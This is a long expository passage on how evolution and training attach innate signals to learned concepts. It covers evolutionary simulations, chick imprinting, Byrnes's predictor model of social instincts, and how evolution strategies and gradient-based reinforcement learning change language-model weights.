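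*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0 variant has disappeared by about generation 20, when the genes are about 55 per cent 1 and 45 per cent ?. That takes some 20,000 organisms, far fewer than a million, but with up to 1,000 guesses each, they can make as many as 20 million guesses. Most of the searching still takes place, but within lifetimes, where a guess takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem.

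Fontanari and Santos object that the original result showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. For a learned setting to become innate, the ?s must also disappear, and selection against the last few is weak. An organism with two ?s needs about four guesses on average and scores 19.92, almost as much as one born with the right settings. In one of their runs, every organism had a ? at the same position by generation 91. The model has no mutation, so that connection would always have to be learned.

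They therefore ran the simulation until all the organisms were genetically identical, and repeated it between 100,000 and 100 million times, depending on the settings. With learning, the correct setting became fully innate in only 16.7 per cent of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, they estimated the chance at about one in ten million, extrapolating from easier cases. Very easy learning reduced the chance of a fully innate setting, because organisms with several switches then did nearly as well as those with none.

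A second simulation, Houghton's own, shows more simply how selection slows as the pressure weakens. Its organisms don't learn, but they form groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes per organism rises quickly to 16 and then more slowly, because a group at that level already succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

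The main weakness of Hinton and Nowlan's model, when applied to learned concepts, is that each gene controls one particular connection, the same one in every organism. Selection therefore makes innate the setting of a connection whose location the genome already specified. Hinton and Nowlan say that they made this assumption for simplicity and that the argument would also work if each gene affected many connections. They also explain why a genome can't copy what an animal has learned. Finding the genes that would produce the finished brain would require working backwards through learning and development, which is very hard to compute even when the desired result is known.

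The organism must also be able to recognise when it has found the right setting, or it would go on guessing. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability has to exist before learning can guide selection. A real animal would need an innate signal of success, such as relief from hunger, which selection would have had to build earlier.

### Selecting networks for what they can learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026) tried a similar idea with modern neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint that eLife published with its reviews. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent and scored the result. They made the next generation by copying the best three networks' weights from before that training and adding random noise. Selection therefore favoured networks that were good at learning the task, without passing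 on the learned weights.

After 2,000 generations of this, the evolved network showed no visible skill at balancing a pole on a moving cart. It kept the pole up for an average of 5.28 time steps, compared with 6.88 for an untrained network and the maximum of 1,000 for both ordinary selection and ordinary training. In a second task, networks had to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. The evolved networks were again no better before training, but they learned much faster. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the training data to reach over 99 per cent accuracy, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

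Achieving this saving took about 40 million training passes, because each of the 4,000 generations had 100 networks and each network was trained for 100 passes. In biological evolution, all the descendants who inherit the result can benefit from such a long search, but searching this way is a slow way to prepare a network for one task.

The eLife editors called the study useful and its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that go through short rounds of training and noise without selection, because the paper doesn't show how much selection contributes. The same reviewer found inheriting a full set of weights biologically implausible, given how little information a genome can hold. Another reviewer thought the method rediscovered earlier techniques for finding starting weights from which a network learns quickly, and noted that Hinton and Nowlan had already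 kept learned settings out of the genes.

The evolved networks' internal activity gives a reason to doubt that selection made a targeted edit. Networks trained on these facts normally separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. The evolved networks separated all the levels at once. The second reviewer suspected that selection had simply pushed the representations of all the items apart, which would make any set of facts about them easier to learn without targeting a particular concept.

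### Evolution strategies in language models

Developers can also use random variation to edit a network that has already formed its concepts. A method called evolution strategies makes many slightly altered copies of a trained network, scores each copy's behaviour, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the version now used on language models. Let θ be the network's weights and ε₁ to ε<sub>*N*</sub> be lists of random numbers, one number for each weight. Copy *n* has weights θ + σε<sub>*n*</sub>, where σ sets the size of the changes. Its score, rescaled so that the average copy gets zero, is *r*<sub>*n*</sub>. The new weights are

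θ′ = θ + (α/*N*) Σ *r*<sub>*n*</sub>ε<sub>*n*</sub>

where α sets the step size.

With only two copies, the rescaled scores are +1 for the better one and −1 for the worse. If a weight that affects the score has ε values of +1 in the better copy and −1 in the worse, it moves by (α/2)(1 + 1) = α in the right direction. A weight that has no effect on the score, but happens to have ε values of 0.8 and 0.3 in the same two copies, still moves by (α/2)(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25α. The method doesn't distinguish weights that caused a good score from weights that were merely changed alongside them.

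More copies help because the accidental movements tend to cancel, but they cancel slowly. With *N* copies, an irrelevant weight typically moves by α/√*N* in each step, or 0.18α for 30 copies. A language model can have a billion such weights, and their combined movement has a length of about α√(1,000,000,000/30), or 5,800α, while the movement in the useful direction is at most about α. Over many steps, the useful movement adds up faster because it keeps going the same way while the rest changes direction at random. *Hyper-ES* (2026) uses geometry to reach the same conclusion that almost every random change to a huge network is nearly at right angles to the direction that reduces the error, and that the irrelevant movement accumulates as drift.

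Given these figures, surprisingly few copies are enough. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights in this way and reports strong results on several benchmarks. It used a population of 30, although researchers had generally assumed that the method needed thousands. The number needed depends partly on the score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier work used only a single pair of copies, one with the random change added and one with it subtracted. That was enough because the score was a smooth measure of error, which nearly always differs a little between two copies. If the score is only right or wrong, most pairs tie and give no information, so about 30 copies are needed to find a difference. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language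 model from scratch takes far more copies.

Evolution strategies also use more information from each round than natural selection does. Keeping the best of 30 copies supplies at most 4.9 bits, while ranking all 30 can supply up to 108. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on number puzzles. With small random changes, some copies beat their parent. With larger ones almost none did, so a breeder who kept only copies that beat their parent would have made almost no progress. Yet training with the larger changes produced the better models. The formula allows this because, even when every copy is worse than its parent, the average still moves in the direction of the changes that did less harm.

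The side effects are much less encouraging for targeted edits. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a form of gradient training that scores several answers to the same question against one another. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, evolution strategies moved the weights orders of magnitude further than GRPO did. They changed weights throughout the network, while GRPO left about 95 per cent almost unchanged. The paper links this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. Much of the movement must be harmless to the new task, or the models wouldn't improve at it, but the score doesn't measure the models' other abilities.

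Developers could add tests of old abilities to the score, but this protects only the abilities they think to test. *Hyper-ES* instead limits the search to a small set of directions known to reduce the error. This removes most of the accidental movement, but the search is no longer blind, because something other than random variation has to find those directions first.

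## How innate signals become attached to learned concepts

A duckling's genes can't contain a picture of its mother, because every brood has a different mother, yet the duckling soon follows her and avoids other ducks. It learns whom to follow through imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to a conspicuous object by spending time near it soon after hatching. Douglas Spalding first described imprinting and Konrad Lorenz made it famous, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that a domestic chick can develop a preference for an object after looking at it for as little as 15 minutes. Researchers can study the innate signal and the learned result separately in chicks, which is much harder with a person's fear of spiders.

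### What chicks prefer before and after learning

Chicks reared in the dark prefer some objects to others the first time they see them. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes experiments in which these chicks approached a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's presumed ancestor. The researchers then took the model apart and showed chicks the pieces in various positions. Something about the head and neck attracted them, and later experiments narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The chicks also approached a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

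Other innate preferences are simpler. The same MRI study lists the colour red, which is prominent on a hen's head, and movement that starts without a push. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that movement and sound are the most effective ways to make a chick approach. Around a nest, these cues usually lead to a hen, so they work as a proxy signal even though none of them identifies one.

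This signal varies between breeds, so selection could adjust it. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds chose between a stuffed hen and a scrambled version of it. In the first five minutes, the chicks as a whole preferred the intact hen, and the breeds didn't differ significantly. Over the full test, one breed's preference differed from the other two.

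Brain damage can remove the learned preference while leaving much of the innate one. McCabe reviews experiments in which researchers destroyed a region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM. Chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but chicks trained with the stuffed jungle fowl lost only part of theirs, apparently because some of their attraction to the fowl had never depended on training.

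The drug valproic acid seems to do the opposite. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* found that chicks exposed to it before hatching had weaker innate preferences, yet imprinted on artificial objects about as well as untreated chicks. The untreated chicks had an average preference score of 0.635, where 0.5 means no preference. With fewer than 30 chicks in each group, the experiment could have missed a loss of half the learned preference, so it's only moderate evidence that the drug spared imprinting. Together with the brain lesion results, it still suggests that the innate preference and the learned attachment depend on different mechanisms.

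Chicks imprint most readily in a sensitive period that typically lasts several days, although McCabe notes that its length varies a lot. They can still learn after this period ends, but once a chick has an attachment, it avoids unfamiliar objects and so gets little chance to learn about them. When researchers imprinted chicks on a green or blue ball and then gave them long exposure to the other colour, the chicks' preference switched. In a later experiment, chicks that spent three days alone after such a switch went back to preferring the first object, so the original attachment was more durable than it had seemed.

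A bird can also learn much more than the cue that started the learning. After 15 minutes with a red or yellow object, chicks worked a pedal to see the other colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. McCabe suggests that this brief preference for slight novelty helps a chick see its mother from several sides and learn that all the views belong to her. Ducklings can also learn a relation. After about half an hour with an object made of two matching parts, they preferred new objects whose parts matched.

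### Proxy matching and its limits

The same learning goes wrong when the cue comes from something else, as when young birds imprint on people, boots or boxes. In the discussion of *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, one participant argued that such errors reveal how evolution gets around information inaccessibility, by a method the participant called proxy matching. A simple innate circuit responds to any large, moving thing that stays nearby. For a young bird this is nearly always its parent, so the innate signal occurs when the brain's new, still rough representation of the parent is active. The signal connects that representation to the behaviour of following, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The innate circuit can do this without defining a parent, as long as it favours the parent over whatever else is around at that stage.

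The participant also applied the idea to people. Siblings who grow up apart sometimes find each other attractive, perhaps because an innate rule treats whoever was most familiar in childhood as family. People also get angry at objects that can't have wronged them. Proxy matching would produce these errors, but they're weak evidence for it because ordinary learned associations also produce errors.

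Turner replied that imprinting doesn't raise the problem, because it starts from something the bird can sense directly. He asked what the cue could be for something like being cheated, which people care about punishing in many kinds of situations. He had considered physical signs of anger and found them implausible as the cue. A person also usually gets angry only after concluding that someone cheated, so the anger can't explain how the brain first picked out that conclusion.

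Turner is right that the innate detector responds only to a sensory cue. His reply is less convincing about how abstract the learned target can be, since ducklings can imprint on sameness, which isn't a particular colour or shape. Proxy matching seems to require a crude cue that occurs early and often, but the learner can then attach the response to something more abstract. Imprinting doesn't show whether this ever extends to a concept like cheating.

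The discussion also did not settle what kind of connection imprinting creates. The cue might help innate circuits find a learned concept and respond to it from then on. Or it might act as a reward, so that the learner develops whatever concepts help it get more of that reward. In that case, innate circuits would keep responding only to the cue, and the concept would matter because of how the learner uses it. The participant who described these possibilities expected both to occur.

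Another participant suggested that genes could build a face detector and link the face a child sees most often to reward. Turner accepted that this could work but doubted that it would locate the child's concept of family. The mechanism would also respond to adoptive parents, which the participant thought was what happens in real families. A mechanism that finds the right people in most childhoods may be precise enough for natural selection.

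### Training a readout inside the brain

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes published in 2024 and revised as a preprint in May 2026, gives a more detailed mechanism. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that starts with random connections and learns, including the cortex, and a part specified by genes, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

A short-term predictor connects the two parts. This small circuit receives activity from the cortex, learns to predict an innate signal using that signal as feedback, and sends its output back to the brainstem. Genes can specify where the signal comes from and where the output goes, because those locations are predictable. They don't have to specify which cells in the cortex represent spiders, since the predictor learns which of its many inputs tend to be active when the innate signal occurs. Turner's address argument therefore doesn't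 rule out this mechanism.

A simple version of the learning rule is

Δ*w* = η(label − output)*x*

Here *x* lists each input's activity and *w* lists its weight. The output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and η is the learning rate. The label is 1 when the innate alarm goes off and 0 when it doesn't. For a single layer of weights like this one, the rule is a form of gradient descent.

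Suppose the predictor has inputs for a spider, a basement and a daydream, with all weights at 0 and η = 0.5. Someone sees a spider in the basement and pays attention mostly to the spider, so *x* = (1, 0.2, 0). The alarm sets the label to 1 while the output is still 0, so the weights become (0.5, 0.1, 0). The next day a friend tells the person, "There's a spider behind you." This activates the spider concept, so the predictor outputs 0.5 and the person tenses up.

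The basement's weight of 0.1 is a small side effect, like the one in Byrnes's exercise bike example. If the person later looks around the basement and nothing happens, then *x* = (0, 1, 0), the label is 0, and the weight falls to 0.05.

The daydream gained no weight because it had stopped by the time the predictor learned. If it had still been fully active, it would have gained 0.5, the same as the spider, and the person might have felt a jolt whenever the daydream came back. Byrnes thinks an innate reflex usually prevents this. When the spider detector goes off, the reflex turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces attention onto what the eyes are seeing. The cortex has to stop daydreaming because its current thought must fit the scene in view.

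A participant in the discussion of Turner's essay described research that also gives attention a central role. Researchers used to think the brain's fear system was innately biased towards snakes and spiders. More recent work suggests that their shapes draw extra attention from the sensory system, which makes any fear present at the time more likely to become attached to them.

### When the predictor should stop learning

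Imagination could undo what the predictor has learned. If the person imagines a spider, then *x* = (1, 0, 0), but the innate detector doesn't fire, so the label is 0. The output is 0.5, so the rule lowers the spider's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. Imagining a second spider would lower it to 0.125, and thinking about spiders for an evening could remove most of the fear.

Setting η to zero while the person is imagining avoids this. The weight stays at 0.5 and the predictor can still trigger the alarm, but it doesn't learn from the missing spider. Byrnes thinks the brainstem can control learning rates in this way, depending on what the cortex is attending to. In the example, η has to be above zero when the person looks around the basement and zero when they imagine a spider there, so it must depend on whether the cortex is attending to the senses. Byrnes also thinks the brainstem sometimes accepts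 the predictor's output in place of its own signal. The label then equals the output, so the weights don't change, whatever η is.

Byrnes sketches how the same mechanism could produce imprinting in geese. An innate detector for objects that look roughly like a mother trains a predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then the learning rate drops permanently to zero. He calls this casual speculation and says he knows little about geese. McCabe's evidence suggests that, at least in chicks, learning does not stop permanently, because they can become attached to a second and even a third object.

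Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the short-term predictors, which he calls "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning rates, and about using it to explain how people read each other's feelings, although these ideas are newer. He regards the specific circuits for compassion and status as speculative and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he rewrote his account of the second group to remove errors and dropped an example about a spider interrupting a daydream, which he thought he had described badly. He still believes that brains face the problem it illustrated and solve it by controlling learning.

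He is also less confident about where in the brain this happens than about the general mechanism. He thinks most of these predictors are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala or nearby structures, but for the one that reads feelings, he lists several possible regions and says he really doesn't know.

### Reading another person's feelings

The brainstem has direct signals for a person's own state, such as pain or physical arousal, but no simple visual detector could respond to a friend's disappointment. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise the person's own feelings and then uses the same readout for other people's.

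The readout is a short-term predictor whose inputs are the cortex's concepts of bodily feelings. It learns only while people attend to signals from their own bodies (interoception). Then the concept of pleasure tends to be active when the brainstem's pleasure signal is on, so the predictor gives that concept a large weight. Byrnes compares this to a linear probe, a simple readout that interpretability researchers train on a network's activations to detect a chosen property. If he's right, genes can build a brain that trains a probe on its own concepts, with no need for a description of those concepts in the genes or from an outside observer.

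Suppose someone then notices a friend, Zoe. An innate detector for other people triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. For a fraction of a second, the reflex disconnects the concepts of bodily feelings from the person's own body. Those concepts can now respond to whatever else the person is thinking about, which is Zoe. If she's smiling, the concept of pleasure becomes weakly active, because the person has learned that smiling goes with pleasure. The predictor responds to the concept as usual. A gate that opens only during the reflex then passes the predictor's output to the innate circuits, which can treat it as a sign of how someone else feels.

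The learning rate has to be zero here too. Suppose the pleasure concept has a weight of 0.8 and Zoe's smile activates it at 0.3 while the observer feels no pleasure. If the learning rate η were 0.5, each smile would reduce the weight by about 4.5 per cent, leaving it at 0.32 after 20 smiles. People who spent much time with cheerful friends while feeling glum would gradually lose the ability to recognise pleasure in others.

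Byrnes then adds a speculative circuit for compassion and spite. Roughly,

*v* = *a* × *f* × *p*

where *p* is how pleased the other person seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is how much seems to be at stake in the encounter, and *v* is how good or bad the observer feels. A friend in distress has a negative *p*, which makes the observer feel bad. The same distress in an enemy makes *v* positive, which would explain why people enjoy a rival's misfortune. Byrnes doesn't think the real relation is simply multiplication, partly because very high stakes can feel unpleasant whatever the other person feels.

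Animal experiments support Byrnes's account only indirectly. He mentions studies in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, or released one from restraint, but only if they were on friendly terms with it. Rats could do this without reading feelings if a happy rat makes a certain squeak and they find the sound itself rewarding. Byrnes suggests that a full map of the connections in a mouse brain would help test his account. Researchers could also start from an innate detector for other animals and trace which cells it connects to, since these should include the cells behind the social attention reflex.

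One reader preferred a simpler explanation, that people have innate detectors for facial expressions, including some too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes doubts this because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also points out that people quickly notice other things that trigger innate reactions, such as a ball flying at their face. It would be odd, then, if tiny expressions affected people many times a day without ever being noticed.

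In Byrnes's account, the innate circuits can respond to what others feel but not directly to what they see or think. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, an observer's cortex can work that out, but the brainstem has no signal for saxophones and so nothing to train a predictor with. The mechanism therefore works only for concepts that regularly occur with one of the brainstem's own signals. Those signals are few, but people can feel stressed or pleased about almost anything.

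### Picking out a concept by examples

A participant in the discussion of Turner's essay proposed a more general method. A genome might encode ten pictures of trees, and after the brain formed, some process would present them and connect an innate circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly. The pictures were only an illustration, and the participant thought a compressed set of conditions would work. The conditions for death might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act.

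Examples alone can leave several candidate concepts. Ten pictures of trees probably also show leaves and daylight, so the search would need counterexamples such as a hedge and a sunny beach. Death poses a further problem because people also learn the concepts of illness and helplessness, which Turner thought would be just as inaccessible as death.

Someone else objected that people's concepts vary too much for this to work. Cultures differ in how they think of death, and children often have to be told that it's bad or that it isn't a long sleep. If the fear were hard-wired to the concept, children should start to feel it as soon as they grasped what death is. The participant answered that the concepts only have to agree where it mattered to our ancestors, for instance that a dead lion can't attack. Even people who believe in ghosts accept that the dead are less able to do ordinary things.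 This answers the objection about cultures but not the one about children, and the participant conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears instead.

Byrnes's predictor gets much the same result, but the genome only has to contain the innate detector and the learning rule, not a set of examples. The detector labels spiders as the person encounters them, and moments when it doesn't fire provide the counterexamples. But someone who never meets anything that sets off the detector gets no positive examples, whereas a stored set would be available to everyone.

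### Binding through bodily signals

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit responded to Turner's essay by arguing that the genome had little need to search the cortex for concepts, because animals already had goals before they had a cortex. Organisms with no nervous system find food and avoid danger, and a single cell can grow into an elephant with a reliable shape. Genes were therefore already controlling complicated processes in the body before the cortex evolved. The cortex then received information about these older systems through interoception.

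Kulveit explains the rest with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to make some of the predictions come true. Genes fix certain predictions, such as the prediction that one isn't hungry, so that learning can't revise them. Hunger conflicts with that prediction, and the brain learns about food because eating removes the conflict. A hungry person's concept of a bakery therefore becomes connected to hunger, even though the genome doesn't contain that concept.

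A later review of the essay argues that concepts learned partly to predict the body's signals are connected to those signals from the start, so little remains to be done to link the two. It claims that anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their own body reacts. Turner asked whether researchers know that this gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The reaction shows that a thought can trigger an old bodily response, but Byrnes's predictor would produce the same reaction, so this test can't show which mechanism made the connection.

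Turner also couldn't see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify. Kulveit's account works best for states that the body already regulates, such as hunger. For a concept about another person, it needs something like Byrnes's readout or an early cue from contact with parents. Kulveit's and Byrnes's accounts are compatible, since both use bodily signals to give meaning to learned concepts, but Byrnes specifies when the learning has to stop.

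### Social status as a test case

Social status is a harder test because people recognise it in many forms. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that natural selection made people want an abstract concept. People work for decades to gain prestige in fields that didn't exist when humans evolved. They also seek it on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they can't just be pursuing long gazes or respectful voices.

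The essay challenges a common explanation of why people don't try to maximise their genetic fitness, meaning their success in passing on genes through their own children and those of relatives. The explanation is that selection can only make people want things close to what they sense, such as sweet food. Heterosexual men's preferences for certain bodily features fit this well, since a man may still find a woman attractive after learning that she's infertile. But no similar list of features seems to cover the status that people want.

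Byrnes thinks that the desire begins, indirectly, with sensory evidence. When Zoe walks up to someone, makes eye contact and says "hey", she repeatedly triggers that person's social attention reflex while she is probably thinking about them. If she seems pleased, she's probably pleased with them. The compassion circuit therefore rewards being liked more often than its wiring alone would suggest. Predictors then extend the reward to similar situations, including a kind reply from a stranger online, so the brainstem doesn't have to represent status or the internet.

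Byrnes thinks the reward from being admired is stronger when the interaction feels more important. He previously thought that people want admiration mainly from those they admire. His nine-year-old tries hard to impress his parents, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. This example fits both views, because a child might admire his parents and also depend on them.

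Critics questioned whether status was ever a target that selection could hit. One said that people inherit various desires and use the word "status" for whatever those desires lead them to pursue. If genes had led people to want something slightly different, they would have called that status instead. The same critic said that learning that grooming is a sign of status in some primates hadn't made them want to be groomed. The essay raises a similar doubt in a footnote, and Byrnes agrees that if the definition of status already depends on what people want, it may be unclear how far their desires match it.

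Another critic thought the essay had mixed several things together. People use their understanding of the world and long-term plans to seek status. But most have separate motives, such as wanting praise or fearing embarrassment, and nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether these add up to one goal. The critic noted that long-term planning is just as common in romance, where the essay says people respond to features close to the senses.

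The example shows that an innate motive can extend far beyond the situations that trained it, which is strong evidence that evolved desires aren't limited to immediate sensations. It's weaker evidence that selection made a targeted edit to the concept of status. If Byrnes is right, people want approval, which usually comes with status. Many people could get approval without status if they became attached to artificial companions that constantly flattered them, a possibility Byrnes raises. His mechanism also doesn't show that selection could have made people want genetic fitness. The brainstem has a signal for a person's own pleasure, which overlaps with a friend's pleasure, but it has no signal for anything that overlaps with genetic fitness in the same way.

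Byrnes's circuit would also do poorly on the isolated-effect test. It produces compassion, spite and the wish for admiration, so a gene that strengthened the whole circuit would affect all three. But he thinks the balance among them can differ from person to person. Someone who reacts weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact would get the reward mostly when others are paying attention to them, and so would care more about being liked than about others' welfare. A gene that changed those reactions might shift the balance, but it would probably also change how the person responds to many other sights and sounds.

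### Whether the learner could undo the link

Compassion can be unpleasant, so a person has a reason to get rid of it. One reader of Byrnes's account asked why the brain doesn't disconnect a friend's pain from its own distress, or stop thinking that the friend is in pain.

The learning rule is a partial answer. It changes the weights to make the output match the label, whether or not the output is pleasant, so a painful but accurate prediction produces no error to correct. The learning rate is also zero while the person is thinking about someone else's feelings. At other times, the person's own pains and pleasures keep training the readout.

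Byrnes thinks knowledge is protected in a similar way. The cortex learns about the world by predicting what will happen, so a belief doesn't disappear just because it hurts. He compares getting rid of a painful belief to teleporting, which people would often find rewarding but can't do. They also can't decide to forget mathematics they've learned.

People can still avoid thinking about another person's pain. Those who work with trauma victims sometimes burn out and quit, and people often see less of a friend who is always miserable. The connection between the friend's pain and their own distress stays intact, but they avoid triggering it. Byrnes considers this a real weakness and says we need to explain why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend.

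The reader also worried that people could make themselves feel good by pretending that an unhappy friend is happy. Byrnes replied that people can't usually think "Sally is happy" while knowing that she isn't, although motivated reasoning sometimes leads them to that thought indirectly. He believes that wishing to think so doesn't activate the readout in the right way. He declined to explain why in public because the explanation would involve details of how the brain works, so readers can't assess that part of his answer.

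Drift in the learned concept could also break the link. Another reader raised this problem about imprinting, since a mother's appearance changes and the young bird's brain changes even more. The predictor could keep learning, but after the sensitive period it would have no independent signal to learn from. Byrnes considered a rule that whenever the predictor gives a probability above 95 per cent that something is the mother, it trains as if the probability were 100 per cent. That might keep the link attached to her as the representation changes, or it might slowly train the predictor to respond to random patterns. He also suggested that an adolescent goose might switch to another mechanism, such as wanting to be near the geese it knows best.

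## How gradient training changes some connections and not others

Byrnes's short-term predictor has a single layer of weights, so each weight acts directly on the output, which the brain can compare with a label. Most of a language model's weights are many layers away from its output, and nobody can supply a label for what a unit in the middle should have output. Gradient descent can still correct these weights by using the chain rule.

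### A network with two paths

A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has two inputs, and each has its own path to the output:

*y* = *v*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂*x*₂

Let *x*₁ be 1 when the network sees a spider and *x*₂ be 1 when it sees a ladder, and let *y* be the strength of its alarm. All four weights start at 0.5. The trainer shows the network a spider, which is the input (1, 0), and wants an output of 1. The actual output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is half the squared error:

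*L* = ½(*y* − 1)²

The chain rule splits a weight's effect on the loss into steps and multiplies them. Raising *w*₁ changes the output at a rate of *v*₁*x*₁, and raising the output changes the loss at a rate of *y* − 1, which is −0.75. The gradients on the first path are therefore

∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = (*y* − 1)*v*₁*x*₁ = −0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.375

∂*L*/∂*v*₁ = (*y* − 1)*w*₁*x*₁ = −0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.375

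For the ladder path, the same formulas contain *x*₂ in place of *x*₁. Since *x*₂ is 0, both gradients are 0.

Gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.4, *v*₁ and *w*₁ both rise from 0.5 to 0.65. The output for a spider rises to 0.4225, while the output for a ladder stays at 0.25.

Evolution strategies would also have changed the ladder weights slightly. In gradient training, the chain rule gives these weights a correction of exactly zero because the ladder path was inactive.

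### When two concepts share a path

Now suppose that the first path also responds to ladders, at 0.3 of the strength:

*y* = *v*₁*w*₁(*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂) + *v*₂*w*₂*x*₂

The calculation for a spider doesn't change, so the same step raises its output from 0.25 to 0.4225. But the output for a ladder now rises too, from 0.325 to about 0.377, although the trainer never showed the network a ladder. This increase of 0.052 is 30 per cent of the intended change. If training continues until the spider output reaches 1, the ladder output ends up at 0.55. Superposition produces these side effects because concepts that share units also share the weights that training changes.

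We can estimate the size of a side effect from the gradients. With the weights in the order *v*₁, *w*₁, *v*₂, *w*₂, the gradient of the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for a spider and (0.15, 0.15, 0.5, 0.5) for a ladder. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives an overlap of 0.15. The spider gradient's overlap with itself is 0.5, so a small training step that raises the spider output should raise the ladder output by about 30 per cent as much. If the overlap between the two were negative, the same step would lower the ladder output. In a large network trained with small steps, this overlap predicts how far training on one example will shift the output for another.

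The trainer can remove this side effect by adding ladder examples whose target is the old output of 0.325. Training then raises the combined strength of the first path to 1 and lowers that of the second to 0.025, which keeps the ladder output at 0.3 + 0.025 = 0.325. The trainer doesn't need to know that the two concepts share a path. But this edit changes all four weights, while the one with the side effect changed only two, and it moves the weights further in total (0.86 compared with 0.71). It also protects only ladders, so a teapot that used the first path would still set off more alarm than before.

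### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Developers usually adapt language models by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged across seven algorithms and ten models, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

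The researchers then repeated the training from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first run and scored as well or slightly better on the tests. When they trained with a different random seed, about 60 per cent of the changed weights were the same, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance.

The changed weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix in the network, even though the result looks like a targeted edit. The changes to each matrix also pointed in almost as many independent directions as its size allows. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning itself wasn't the main reason so many weights stayed the same. About 90 per cent stayed the same when they used supervised fine-tuning on answers the model would probably have written itself, but under 8 per cent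 did when they used one of the same reinforcement learning algorithms on unfamiliar answers. A model that already tends to produce the right answers needs less change to produce them more often.

Later researchers questioned whether training had really left most of the weights unchanged. Language models commonly use a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change that shows up after rounding is roughly 0.00008. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 updates in the same direction to change the rounded weight. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes accumulate.

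Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent had the same value after rounding. Training was adjusting almost all the weights, but by amounts too small to change their rounded values. This conflicts with the claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that most weights remained untouched throughout training.

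The share of weights counted as changed also depends on the test used. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that accounts for how rounding varies with a weight's size. By that test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore still changed fewer weights, but the gap was smaller for some models. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

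Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The visible changes tended to fall in the same rows and columns of the weight matrices. Rounding doesn't explain why these weights change visibly and others don't, and the researchers think the structure of the original model steers updates towards them. To test this, they rotated some of the weight matrices without changing the model's behaviour, and the overlap between runs disappeared. So two networks that behave identically can change in different places when they learn the same thing.

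Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into updates, adjusts the step size for each weight. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that a plain version of gradient descent also changes very few weights in reinforcement learning, so the pattern is not specific to Adam.

The most useful follow-up predicts which weights will matter before training begins. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, gave each weight a score for how strongly the probabilities of the model's own answers respond to a small change in it:

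*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = average of (∂ log π(answer) / ∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>)²

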